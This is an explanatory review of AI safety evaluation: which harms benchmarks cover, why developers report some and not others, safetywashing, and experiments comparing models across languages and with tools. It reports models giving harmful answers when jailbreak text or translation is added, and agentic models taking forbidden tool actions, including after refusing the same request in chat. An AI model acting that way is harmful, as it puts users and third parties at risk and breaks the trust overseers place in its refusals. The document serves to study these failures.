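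Developers used 14 open safety datasets across all 29 releases, six of them only once. The most common was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Eight releases reported it, often as a test of ability instead of safety. The five most popular datasets all dated from 2020 or 2022. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, cites an earlier version of the same count, which found 102 published safety datasets by March 2024 and only 12 in use on leading models. So a shortage of public tests can't explain most of the gaps in these reports.

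Kaiyom and colleagues at Stanford University made a table of 24 prominent models and five safety benchmarks. For each of the 120 combinations, they marked whether the developer or the benchmark's creators had published a full result, a result only for an older version of the model, or nothing. They wrote in the table's heading that prominent models lack coverage, and then ran all the combinations themselves.

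Even a full table of this kind gives little support for a safety claim. The five benchmarks cover six kinds of harm, one benchmark has only 100 prompts, and Kaiyom and colleagues write that their results can't show that any model is safe. They suggest using the table to find ways in which a model is unsafe. For instance, GPT-4 Turbo's poor result on the bias test is informative regardless of what the other tests leave out.

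A larger, more recent count by Reuel and colleagues covers seven kinds of social impact: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They read 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They scored each source from 0 to 3 on each kind of impact. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 meant a vague mention, a 2 meant a concrete result with little about the method, and a 3 meant enough detail for a reader to interpret the result. As a check, two people independently scored a subset of 390 items.

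Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The gap is real, but a large part of it reflects how the sources entered the sample. A release report scores 0 on every topic it omits. The researchers found third-party studies by searching for each topic, so a paper on bias was included because it measured bias, and they kept only peer-reviewed papers. The developers' average also seems to include results from after release, because the 186 release reports alone average 0.56.

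The scores changed a great deal over time. This table gives averages for selected quarters, with the number of release reports in brackets:

| Quarter | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Privacy | Labelling and moderation work | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Q3 (4) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 2023 Q3 (12) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
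| 2024 Q3 (22) | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 2025 Q2 (22) | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 2025 Q3 (11) | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

Reporting more than doubled between the last two quarters, but the recovery was partial. Scores for bias, sensitive content and privacy rose, while environmental reporting kept falling and nobody reported on labelling and moderation work. Only about 8 percent of release reports in the whole sample mentioned that work.

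With so few reports per quarter, the averages also depend on which companies released models. Google's reports averaged 1.30 over the whole period and Mistral's 0.32, so a quarter with more Google models would have a higher average even if no company changed its reporting. Comparing each developer with its own past avoids this problem. Meta reported on bias in some detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. The long decline is therefore better supported than the recovery, which is based on 11 reports.

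### Dangerous capabilities

Reuel and colleagues were studying social impact, so they left out tests of dangerous capabilities such as biosecurity. For the same reason, they looked at but excluded reports that developers had produced with the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research (another independent evaluator). Anthropic's average of 0.51 is therefore a poor measure of how much testing the company does overall, since a developer could publish a hundred pages on biological weapons and still score 0 on all seven topics.

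People who work on catastrophic risks complain that the tests in their own field cover too little. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) argues that the available tests for any one danger address only a few of the ways it could happen. A model might help an attacker with many steps of many different plans, and the tests examine only a few of them. Apollo calls the existing tests spot checks and warns against treating them as a rigorous assessment.

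Apollo's evidence is informal. It describes a consensus among the developers, academics and government staff it had spoken to, and acknowledges that it did not hold structured interviews. Apollo also builds evaluations, so it could benefit from the extra funding it recommends for organisations that do so. But people who write the tests have little reason to belittle their own work. Apollo also offers an argument that doesn't depend on testimony. Developers presumably conclude before a release that a model is hard to jailbreak, yet users had broken almost every recent model within hours or days. If a short search by a few testers misses jailbreaks, it can miss dangerous abilities too.

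Critics who say catastrophic risks are neglected and critics who say social harms are neglected can both be right, because they may be counting different documents. Academic papers contain many tests of bias and offensive content but few of weapons and hacking. Results on weapons and hacking appear mostly in developers' own system cards, which contain little on social harms, and in reports from a few specialised evaluators, some of them confidential.

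*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 40 agent benchmarks with a list of risks and finds that most categories now have at least one benchmark devoted mainly to them. The remaining gaps are smaller and more specific. For example, none of the 40 benchmarks tests whether an agent keeps its safety instructions when it summarises its own history, which any agent that runs for long enough has to do to save space. A summary can silently drop an instruction such as an order never to delete files without asking.

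### Covered but poorly measured

A count of benchmarks includes those that measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of benchmarks presented in 445 articles at leading AI conferences and concluded that very few offer a rigorous evaluation. The sample covers language-model benchmarks in general, so the finding doesn't give a failure rate for safety tests. But safety tests are not obviously easier to get right, since "harmful" is at least as hard to define as "good at reasoning".

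*Bench-2-CoP* counts some questions as testing things they do not measure. Gemini classified 9,502 questions as tests of whether a model can handle several media, but the great majority were text questions that only described something visual, such as a geometry diagram. Most of the questions it counted under misalignment with human values came from philosophy exams about ethical theories, and a model can answer those correctly and still lie. The count also treats a wrong answer to an MMLU question as making up facts, though the model may simply not know the answer. Prandi and colleagues point out these problems and conclude that real coverage is even lower than their figures suggest.

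A test can also be too easy. *HELM Safety* compared nine models' scores on ordinary HarmBench prompts and on versions to which a program had added jailbreaking text. Scores were 26 percent lower on average with the added text. They fell by 10 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 56 percent for an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third place to sixth. Both runs covered the same harms in the same language, so an ordinary coverage matrix would show the cell as tested in either case.

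Scoring rules also lose information. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of their 210 benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their severity levels. Most of the benchmarks would therefore score an insult and instructions for poisoning someone as equal failures.

### How far to trust the counts

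The percentage of risks a benchmark covers depends heavily on the list of risks used. *HELM Safety* covers all six kinds of harm on its own list, while HarmBench, one of its five component benchmarks, reached barely a quarter of the 45 categories in *AIR-BENCH 2024*. The level of detail matters too. SALAD-Bench reached 32 of those 45 categories, but a benchmark can reach a category by testing just one of the specific risks within it. Measured against the full list of 314 specific risks, SALAD-Bench's coverage could in principle be as low as 10 percent, if it tested one risk in each of the 32 categories, or as high as 96 percent, if it tested every risk in those categories and the other 13 contained only one risk each.

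The way questions are grouped can be just as misleading. Prandi and colleagues also sorted the EU's list into four large dangers, including harmful manipulation. Because they counted false statements and bias as parts of manipulation, 88.2 percent of the questions appeared to cover it. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 percent, concerned a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. A company could quote either figure, and a reader would have to look up the grouping to see why they differ.

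Lists also reflect the people who wrote them. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that rules from the EU, the United States and China probably underweight risks that matter elsewhere. A harm that no regulator or company in those places has written down can't be counted as a gap in coverage.

Most of the counts treat all categories as equally important. Academic dishonesty and child sexual abuse are both among the 45 categories in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, so a benchmark could swap one for the other without changing its coverage percentage. Counting questions instead of categories doesn't solve this. One bias dataset in the *SafetyPrompts* review has 459,800 test cases, all made by filling different words into 26 sentence templates, and many of them add almost no new information. Seventeen good questions about weapons could be worth more than all of them. But 17 is so few that if a model got every one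 wrong, and the questions were a random sample of their kind, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of such questions it could answer correctly would still be 16 percent.

Counting benchmarks overstates their variety. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their prompts from older datasets. These reused prompts don't cover any harms that the older datasets missed.

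Unpublished tests bias the counts in the other direction. Of the 16 releases with safety results that Röttger and colleagues examined, 11 used undisclosed data, and three of those (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) reported results only on undisclosed data. Developers may therefore test considerably more than any of these surveys could detect. The amount and quality of this hidden testing are unknown, and the tests may have the same faults as the public ones.

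## Why some harms get tests and others do not

A harm appears in a system card only if someone has built a test for it and the developer has chosen to run that test and publish the result. Different people often make these choices. Of the 144 public safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 69 were built entirely by academics and non-profit staff, and 30 entirely by company staff. A gap can arise because researchers saw little reward in building a test, or because a company saw little reward in running one that existed.

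### What developers choose to report

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025 about why they do or do not evaluate social impacts. One said that these evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Prandi and colleagues found a similar emphasis on the product in the documents of five leading developers, where tests of general knowledge and reasoning were common and tests of bias and truthfulness appeared less often.

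Concern for reputation can encourage testing or discourage publication. One interviewee said that companies focus on toxic output because it already has a place in their risk management, and that bias and unequal performance seem less likely to embarrass them. This fits the published record, where developers cover sensitive content most consistently. Another said that companies report nothing about the environment because it has become a touchy subject and they want to avoid looking bad. Some developers published detailed environmental figures in 2021 and 2022, so missing measurement methods can't fully explain the later lack of reporting.

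One interviewee also cited politics, saying that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". But the few release reports from the same quarter covered bias in more detail than those from the previous quarter, which suggests that companies were not all responding to politics in the same way.

Several interviewees blamed a lack of good methods. One said that no evaluations exist for bias, although Röttger and colleagues found 33 public datasets on the subject. The interviewee probably meant that none fits the context in which people use a particular product, which is a more reasonable complaint. A lack of methods is a weaker excuse for not reporting on the people who label data and moderate content, because a developer could publish how many it employs, where they live and what they earn without inventing a new test.

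Ten interviews can show that a motive exists but not how common it is. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not represent smaller organisations or poorer countries, and few people outside Europe and North America responded. Anonymity may have made the interviewees more candid, but it prevents readers from checking their accounts against what their employers did. The questions were about social impacts, so the answers don't explain why companies test whether their models can help with weapons.

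### What researchers choose to build

Researchers have good reasons to reuse a famous test. Reviewers recognise it, other people's scores are available for comparison, and nobody has to pay for new data. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied dataset reuse across 133 areas of machine learning between 2015 and 2020. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers in an area use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median across areas was 0.60. Concentration had increased since 2015, though less clearly in language processing. Researchers at a handful of elite institutions had created the dominant datasets.

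*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that AI researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as measures of general progress, although those benchmarks are too narrow for that. A benchmark can become influential largely by luck. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers often publish a new benchmark alongside a new model. If the model becomes popular, others adopt the benchmark too, even if its creators chose it for convenience and never meant it to become a standard. The review covers about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks, so it is more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

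More recent figures suggest that influence over benchmarks is still concentrated, even though many more organisations now build models. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) scored language-model benchmarks by their citations and their popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, then divided the credit among the authors' institutions. The Gini coefficient for influence was 0.89, and three countries produced 83 percent of the benchmarks. These numbers are rough, because the team used an AI model to infer each author's institution and did not check its answers against a register. But when Röttger and colleagues counted the affiliations of safety-dataset authors, they also found that 16 of the 20 most productive organisations were in the United States.

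Concentration has advantages. Cebrian and colleagues argue that shared tests make it possible to compare a growing variety of models, and Koch and colleagues point out that poorer research groups benefit when a rich one pays for the data. The drawback for coverage is that people in a few places decide which harms get tests first. A scam common in Kenya is less likely to become a standard test item if few of the people who write them have encountered it.

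The research community doesn't necessarily adopt the best tests. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks on jailbreaks, made-up facts and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Benchmarks tended to collect citations faster when their leading author had a higher h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers someone has written (the correlation was 0.71). Benchmarks with working code also attracted more citations than those with no public code. Prominent researchers may do better work, though, and a citation doesn't prove that anyone ran the test. All 31 benchmarks dealt with fashionable topics, so we can't tell from them whether a test for a neglected harm would attract as much attention.

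People who build safety benchmarks may never find out whether anyone uses them. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five benchmark builders between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). One had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether model developers had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it, but saw little reason to do so without feedback. Four of the five had not updated their benchmarks since publication and did not plan to.

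Harms change after tests are written. One interviewee mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which a set of medical questions written a few years earlier would probably not cover. The interviewees who worked in industry relied on internal tests that they could adapt using red-teaming, user logs and complaints. Five people recruited through professional contacts and social media are too few to describe the whole field, but their accounts suggest one reason why public tests go out of date while companies' private tests keep changing.

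### The cost of measuring a harm

Some tests take little work because a program can write the questions and score the answers. Researchers used sentence templates for 16 of the 33 bias datasets in Röttger and colleagues' review. Of the 14 bias datasets published between 2018 and 2021, 13 dealt with gender, which suits templates because a program can swap "he" for "she" and compare the results. Language models have further reduced the work of writing test items, and they generated all the prompts or questions in 21 of the 102 datasets released from 2023 onwards.

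Reusing old prompts also saves money, but only for harms that already have prompts. Ten of the 43 datasets from 2023 reused existing data, compared with more than half of those from 2024. Röttger and colleagues read the increase as a sign that the field is maturing, and they may be right, since good prompts are worth keeping.

Tests are expensive when it takes expertise to decide what counts as harm. A benchmark developer who worked on mental health told Li, Tang and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which replies were harmful. His team held several training sessions and group discussions, followed by multiple rounds of labelling. Another interviewee thought that forcing raters to agree would be a mistake, because stereotypes differ between regions. On that view, a good test should record a wide range of opinions, which means paying more raters in more places.

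For other harms, outsiders can't get the necessary evidence, however much they spend. To estimate a model's environmental cost, they need to know how much computing it used and where. One person interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that some computing providers won't even reveal a data centre's zip code. Researchers studying labour conditions likewise depend on what developers disclose about their workers and contractors.

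Cost explains gaps in academic work better than it explains gaps at the largest companies. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Anthropic has paid for long test conversations designed by policy experts. Companies this large could afford tests in many more languages, so when they don't run them, they have probably prioritized something else.

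### Tests that improve as models grow

A developer may also prefer tests on which its next model is likely to do well. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues studied which safety benchmarks more capable models tend to do better on. They first gave each model a general ability score, which was the weighted combination of its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks that captured the most variation between models. Then they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by ability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to look less safe.

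| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular falsehoods | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answers correctly when the text settles the matter | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get past its safeguards | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotyped guesses when the text doesn't settle the matter | −0.37 |
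| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked models' general ability or the amount of computing used in training. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. One of their examples involves the unambiguous questions that make up half of BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ's creators included these questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety.

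TruthfulQA was the open safety dataset that developers reported most often in Röttger and colleagues' count. A company that relies on it can expect to report progress with each larger model, even without additional safety work. But companies may choose it for other reasons, since it is also old, familiar and easy to run. They also publish tests of hacking and weapons knowledge, where greater ability makes a model look more dangerous, so they don't avoid every unflattering test.

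A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with general capability. If a more capable model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are safer in that respect, whatever caused the improvement. But the higher score isn't evidence about jailbreaks or flattery, which don't improve in the same way. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The exact correlations may also have changed, because they tested models available in 2024, some of them very small.

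### Risks that the law names

If companies run some evaluations only when regulation requires them, the wording of a law can determine which harms they test for. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, developers of the most powerful models must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks on a similar scale, but have more freedom to decide what those are. The code mentions discriminatory bias as a possible contributor to risk, not as one of the four.

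California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a narrower focus. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. If a chatbot's bad advice contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, the law's definition would not cover them, because they did not come from one incident.

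Other laws protect people against some of the harms that these two texts leave out. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) suggests that companies prioritize hate speech, discrimination and illegal content partly because existing law already covers them. But a law against discrimination doesn't necessarily require a developer to test a general-purpose model for bias before release and publish the results.

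It is hard to tell how much the newer rules have changed testing. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched developers' documents from 2022 to 2025 and found that companies considered malicious use from early on and focused more on hacking and weapons in the later years. Companies may have been preparing for regulation, or lawmakers may have copied a list of risks companies already used. Naming a risk also doesn't create a test for it. The EU's list includes models copying themselves, for example, but the benchmarks Prandi and colleagues checked had no questions about it.

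### Deskilling and addiction

Most of these pressures work against testing for the harms that Chalkidis and Søgaard describe, in which people lose skills by handing their thinking to chatbots (deskilling) or become dependent on them (addiction). In the documents of seven leading model families, developers gave these harms far less attention than toxicity, false information or malicious use. Of roughly 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten concerned threats to cognition or mental health. The search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

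The search looked for keywords in titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some relevant papers. Psychologists and education researchers also publish elsewhere, and *Brainrot* draws on some of their studies. Deskilling and addiction have therefore been studied, but there is a gap in the technical work that produces most benchmarks.

The two researchers suggest several causes, though they acknowledge that the list depends heavily on their own perception. No regulation forces companies to look for these harms. Companies also have little financial reason to look, because one remedy is to encourage people to use the companies' products less. The damage is hard to see in a single reply, and researchers who need to publish choose problems that promise quicker results. Reuel and colleagues' interviews support the points about regulation, business motives and measurement, at least for other neglected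 harms.

Chalkidis and Søgaard also argue that industry has captured academic research and that universities follow the companies' priorities. The evidence for this is more mixed. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021, which gives academics a reason to study what companies build. But academics could still study neglected effects of those models, and they helped build most of the public safety datasets.

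A convincing test of deskilling would be slow. Researchers could randomly assign some students to use a chatbot for several months and others to work without one, then test both groups without a chatbot. By the time they had a result, the developer might have replaced the model. A benchmark could instead check whether a chatbot encourages students to try a problem before it gives them the answer. That would be quick and cheap, but it would not show whether the students had learned anything.

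### When leaving a harm untested is right

Spending equally on every cell of a coverage matrix would waste money. Testers should spend more on checking whether a model helps with biological weapons than on checking whether it gives rude replies, even if rude replies are far more common, because the worst outcome is much more severe. They should also consider how likely a fault is and whether a test result would change what anyone does. Ren and colleagues add that safety researchers should pay less attention to problems that larger models are likely to solve anyway. That is reasonable advice for planning research over several years, but it doesn't help people who use today's models.

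Economists call the benefit of finding something out before making a decision the *value of information*. Take the earlier example of a chatbot with a 20 percent chance of giving dangerous advice on self-harm in Swahili, and a test that detects this fault 90 percent of the time with no false alarms. Suppose the test costs $50,000 and the fault would cause harm worth $4 million over the model's lifetime. (Putting a price on such harm is uncomfortable, but a developer with a limited budget does so implicitly.)

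Let p be the chance that a chatbot has a fault, d the chance that a test detects it, H the harm it would cause, R the cost of a remedy that prevents all of that harm, and T the cost of the test. Applying the remedy without testing has an average benefit of pH − R compared with releasing the chatbot as it is. Testing first, and applying the remedy only if the test finds a fault, has an average benefit of pd(H − R) − T.

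The best choice depends on the remedy. In the first case, the developer can spend $10,000 to replace every Swahili reply about self-harm with a message written by local clinicians. In the second, users raise the subject too indirectly for that to work, so the developer would have to delay the Swahili service and retrain the model, which would cost $1 million.

| Choice | Average benefit with the $10,000 remedy | Average benefit with the $1 million remedy |
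|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | $0 | $0 |
| Apply the remedy without testing | $790,000 | −$200,000 |
| Test first, then apply the remedy if needed | $668,200 | $490,000 |

With the cheap remedy, the developer should skip the test and use the clinicians' message. Even a free and perfect test would save only $8,000 on average, by sparing the developer the remedy when the chatbot doesn't need it. With the expensive remedy, the developer should run the test, because without one it wouldn't delay the service on a 20 percent suspicion and would release the chatbot and accept the risk. The harm is equally severe and equally likely in both cases, so a developer can't decide what to test from severity and likelihood alone.

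This calculation includes harm to everyone, but a company may count only what it expects to pay itself. If lawsuits and bad publicity would cost the developer 5 percent of the harm, or $200,000, it would not choose a $1 million remedy whatever the test found. The developer would therefore see the test as a waste of $50,000, even though it would still be worth $490,000 to society. Lawmakers have faced a similar mismatch in medicine, where they reward companies for testing drugs in children.

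The result also depends on the assumed chance of a fault. With the expensive remedy, and counting harm to everyone, the test is worth its cost if that chance is above about 1.9 percent. A developer that assumes 1 percent, perhaps because its English results are good, will decide not to test, and so will have no Swahili results that could show the assumption was wrong. For this reason, a small pilot test can be worthwhile even in a cell that seems unlikely to have a fault.

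Some gaps in published evaluations may come from this kind of careful reasoning. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees described evaluations as a way for companies to make informed decisions based on their tolerance for risk. But product adoption, the political climate and fear of looking bad are not estimates of how severe or likely a harm is, or of how useful a test would be. A developer that has deliberately left a harm untested could publish its estimates and the remedy it chose instead, so that outsiders could challenge the decision.

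## Experiments that compare tested and untested conditions

A developer who skips testing in Swahili because the English results are good assumes that the model behaves much the same in both languages. Researchers can check assumptions like this by testing the same model again under different conditions. Most of these experiments find worse behaviour outside the usual test conditions, but few change only one thing at a time.

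### The same requests in other languages

Gaikwad's *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports a small comparison that takes about two hours on a laptop. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on harmful requests from HarmBench, some standing alone ("standard") and others accompanied by a passage of background text ("contextual"). Software translated the requests into five languages, and a second AI model labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

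| Language | Unsafe replies to 50 standard requests | Unsafe replies to 25 contextual requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 |

None of the 75 English replies were unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 replies in other languages (9.3 percent). Gaikwad's significance test treats the 375 as separate trials, but they come from 75 requests, each translated into five languages, and as few as ten requests could account for all 35 failures. Comparing each language with English separately avoids this problem. Eight requests failed in Swahili but not in English, and none failed only in English. If language made no difference, the chance that all eight would fail in Swahili rather than English would be about 1 in 256. For Tagalog, which had the fewest failures, the equivalent chance is 1 in 32. Luck is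 therefore unlikely to explain the difference in labels, but the labels themselves may be wrong.

The labelling model was small, and no native speaker checked its work. If it wrongly flagged 9.3 percent of safe replies in the five languages and none in English, those errors alone would explain the whole gap. This could be what happened, because Gaikwad's labelling model belongs to a general type of safety filter, built mainly for English, that does much worse on text in African languages. UbuntuGuard, a 2026 benchmark that Gaikwad cites, found this using queries written by 155 African experts. The high Yoruba rate on contextual requests is based on six flagged replies that no Yoruba speaker has read. Native speakers could probably read all 35 flagged replies in an afternoon, though finding harmful replies that the filter missed would take longer.

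Translation errors could lower or raise the rates. A garbled request may look harmless and get a harmless reply, while a clumsy but accurate one may get past safety training that relied on familiar English phrasing. When Gaikwad kept only the requests on which two translation programs roughly agreed, no language's rate changed by more than 2.4 points. This is some evidence that translation errors had little effect, although both programs could have made the same mistakes.

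Weak ability in a language can also look like safety. Gaikwad initially included another 25 requests about copyright, but dropped them because the model would reproduce English song lyrics and couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. This made English look worse on those requests for reasons unrelated to safety. Poor Yoruba might also make some of the model's unsafe answers less useful for causing harm, which a safe-or-unsafe label doesn't record.

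Most other studies also find a gap, but they disagree about its size. In 2023, Yong and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-4 for 79 percent of requests by translating them into languages with little training data. Gaikwad suggests that later safety training has narrowed the gap. That may be true, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 79 percent counted a request if any one of several languages worked. By that rule, Gaikwad's figure would be between 13 and 47 percent, depending on how much the failures in different languages overlap. Tests with MM-ART, an automated method from 2025, found up to 195 percent more safety failures in long non-English conversations than in single English messages. That comparison changes both language and length, so it can't show how much each contributed.

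Two comparisons that mainly vary the language show smaller gaps. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, report that scores on the S-Eval benchmark fell from 55.85 percent in Chinese to 46.15 percent in Swahili. On the MultiJail benchmark, models produced harmful output about three times as often in languages with little training data as in languages with plenty. Mustafa and Wu also point out that translated tests mainly measure whether safety training in English carries over, and leave out harms that people express differently in other places or encounter only there. Of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed, eight used only material written in the language being tested.

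Developers seem to accept that safety training can be less effective outside English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, adds that the same can happen when a message mixes languages.

The national AI safety institutes found a smaller and less regular difference in the joint exercise that included the Kiswahili tests, published in July 2025. According to a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, models working as agents passed about 40 percent of the English tests, slightly more than in other languages overall. For some models and risks, the pass rates were about the same, and for others the English rate was lower. The best result in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for another, so the model probably mattered more than the language. Both results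 were far below the roughly 99 percent that models had reached in an earlier joint exercise on ordinary conversation. The institutes caution that the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, but the drop is large enough to suggest that agents have a problem in every language, including English.

### From answering to acting

Since then, several research teams have given the same model matched requests, once in chat and once with tools. Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six frontier models in six regulated fields. Models that refused a request in text still attempted forbidden actions when they had tools, and 219 such cases remained even when the system prompt stressed safety.

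In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested each of five open models on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. A program checked the models' tool calls against 20 rules, such as a ban on retrieving protected data. The last column below is calculated from their published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe action, if it had refused in chat | Unsafe action, if it had not refused in chat |
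|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |

Every model was less likely to take an unsafe action if it had refused the request in chat. A refusal halved the rate for Llama but made little difference for Qwen, which still took an unsafe action on about half the requests it had refused.

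Errors in the automatic checks probably don't explain these figures. The rules flagged only 1.4 to 3.4 percent of tool-enabled runs with harmless requests, well below most of the rates in the table. Gaikwad's labels have no comparable check. An AI model graded the chat refusals and agreed with a second model 97.4 percent of the time, though both came from Anthropic and could make the same mistakes.

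Weak ability partly explains why Command R looks the safest with tools. It used a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every time it did, the action was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with Llama's 83 percent. A later version that was better at using tools could easily be more dangerous, even if its tendency to refuse harmful requests stayed the same.

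The wording of the system prompt also affects results. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders, the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe actions fell from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen. In *Mind the GAP*, changes in wording moved results by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. A business customer who writes a new system prompt may therefore be running an untested system.

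Gupta and colleagues changed the requests slightly between settings, since the versions with tools mentioned particular tools by name. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept the original requests and changed the surrounding instructions and tools in steps. They gave eight open models harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark. In plain chat, the models refused 92 percent of the time on average. Telling them to act as agents, without giving them tools, made almost no difference (94 percent). Showing them the tools but asking for a reply in ordinary language cut refusals to 69 percent, and telling them to use the tools cut refusals to 53 percent.

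Those averages combine models that behaved very differently. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B each refused about 94 percent of requests in chat. When instructed to use the tools, Gemma refused 78 percent and Llama refused 10 percent. A buyer who compared only the chat results would not have seen this difference.

The grading method also changed, with an AI grader reading the chat replies and a program checking for harmful tool calls. A model that tried to make such a call and failed would presumably count as refusing, which would make the drop look smaller than it was.

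Rodríguez and colleagues could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' internal activity, both with and without tools. With tools, though, the models needed a much stronger internal signal of harm before they refused. This makes it harder to attribute the gap to a failure to recognise harm, at least for these eight models.

Large commercial models show a similar but smaller effect when the tools only help them examine a picture. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) sent 11 models harmful requests that combined text and images. Giving the models tools for zooming, tagging, reading text and running code raised every model's rate of failing to refuse on all three benchmarks, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 14.6 to 16.8 percent, and that of GLM-5V-Turbo, an open model, rose from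 38.7 to 51.3 percent.

The team then gave the models a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture. Failure rates were almost identical with the real tool (34.0 percent) and the fake one (34.2 percent), so using a tool seems to matter more than what it returns. The team suggests that the harmful request gets buried under later material, partly on the evidence that failures became more common as models made more tool calls. Some of that pattern would appear anyway, since a model that refuses at once has no reason to call a tool. Stronger evidence is that repeating the original request and picture just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6 percent.

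The chat ranking carried over much better in the picture experiment than in the AgentHarm experiment. The rank correlation, calculated from the published averages, is 0.95 for the 11 models in the picture experiment and 0.24 for the eight in AgentHarm. A likely reason is that a model with a zoom tool still produces a written answer, while a model in AgentHarm has to decide whether to act. Eight models are too few for a precise figure, and the two samples differ in other ways. Even a high rank correlation shows only that the order was similar. In the picture experiment, estimates based on the chat results alone would have been below the actual failure rates with tools for all 11 models.

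### Robots

A written answer differs most from an action when a model controls a machine. In September 2026, a start-up called Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which three AI models controlled real robot arms. Each model received each of five dangerous tasks 20 times, for 300 trials in all. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 safety refusals across these trials.

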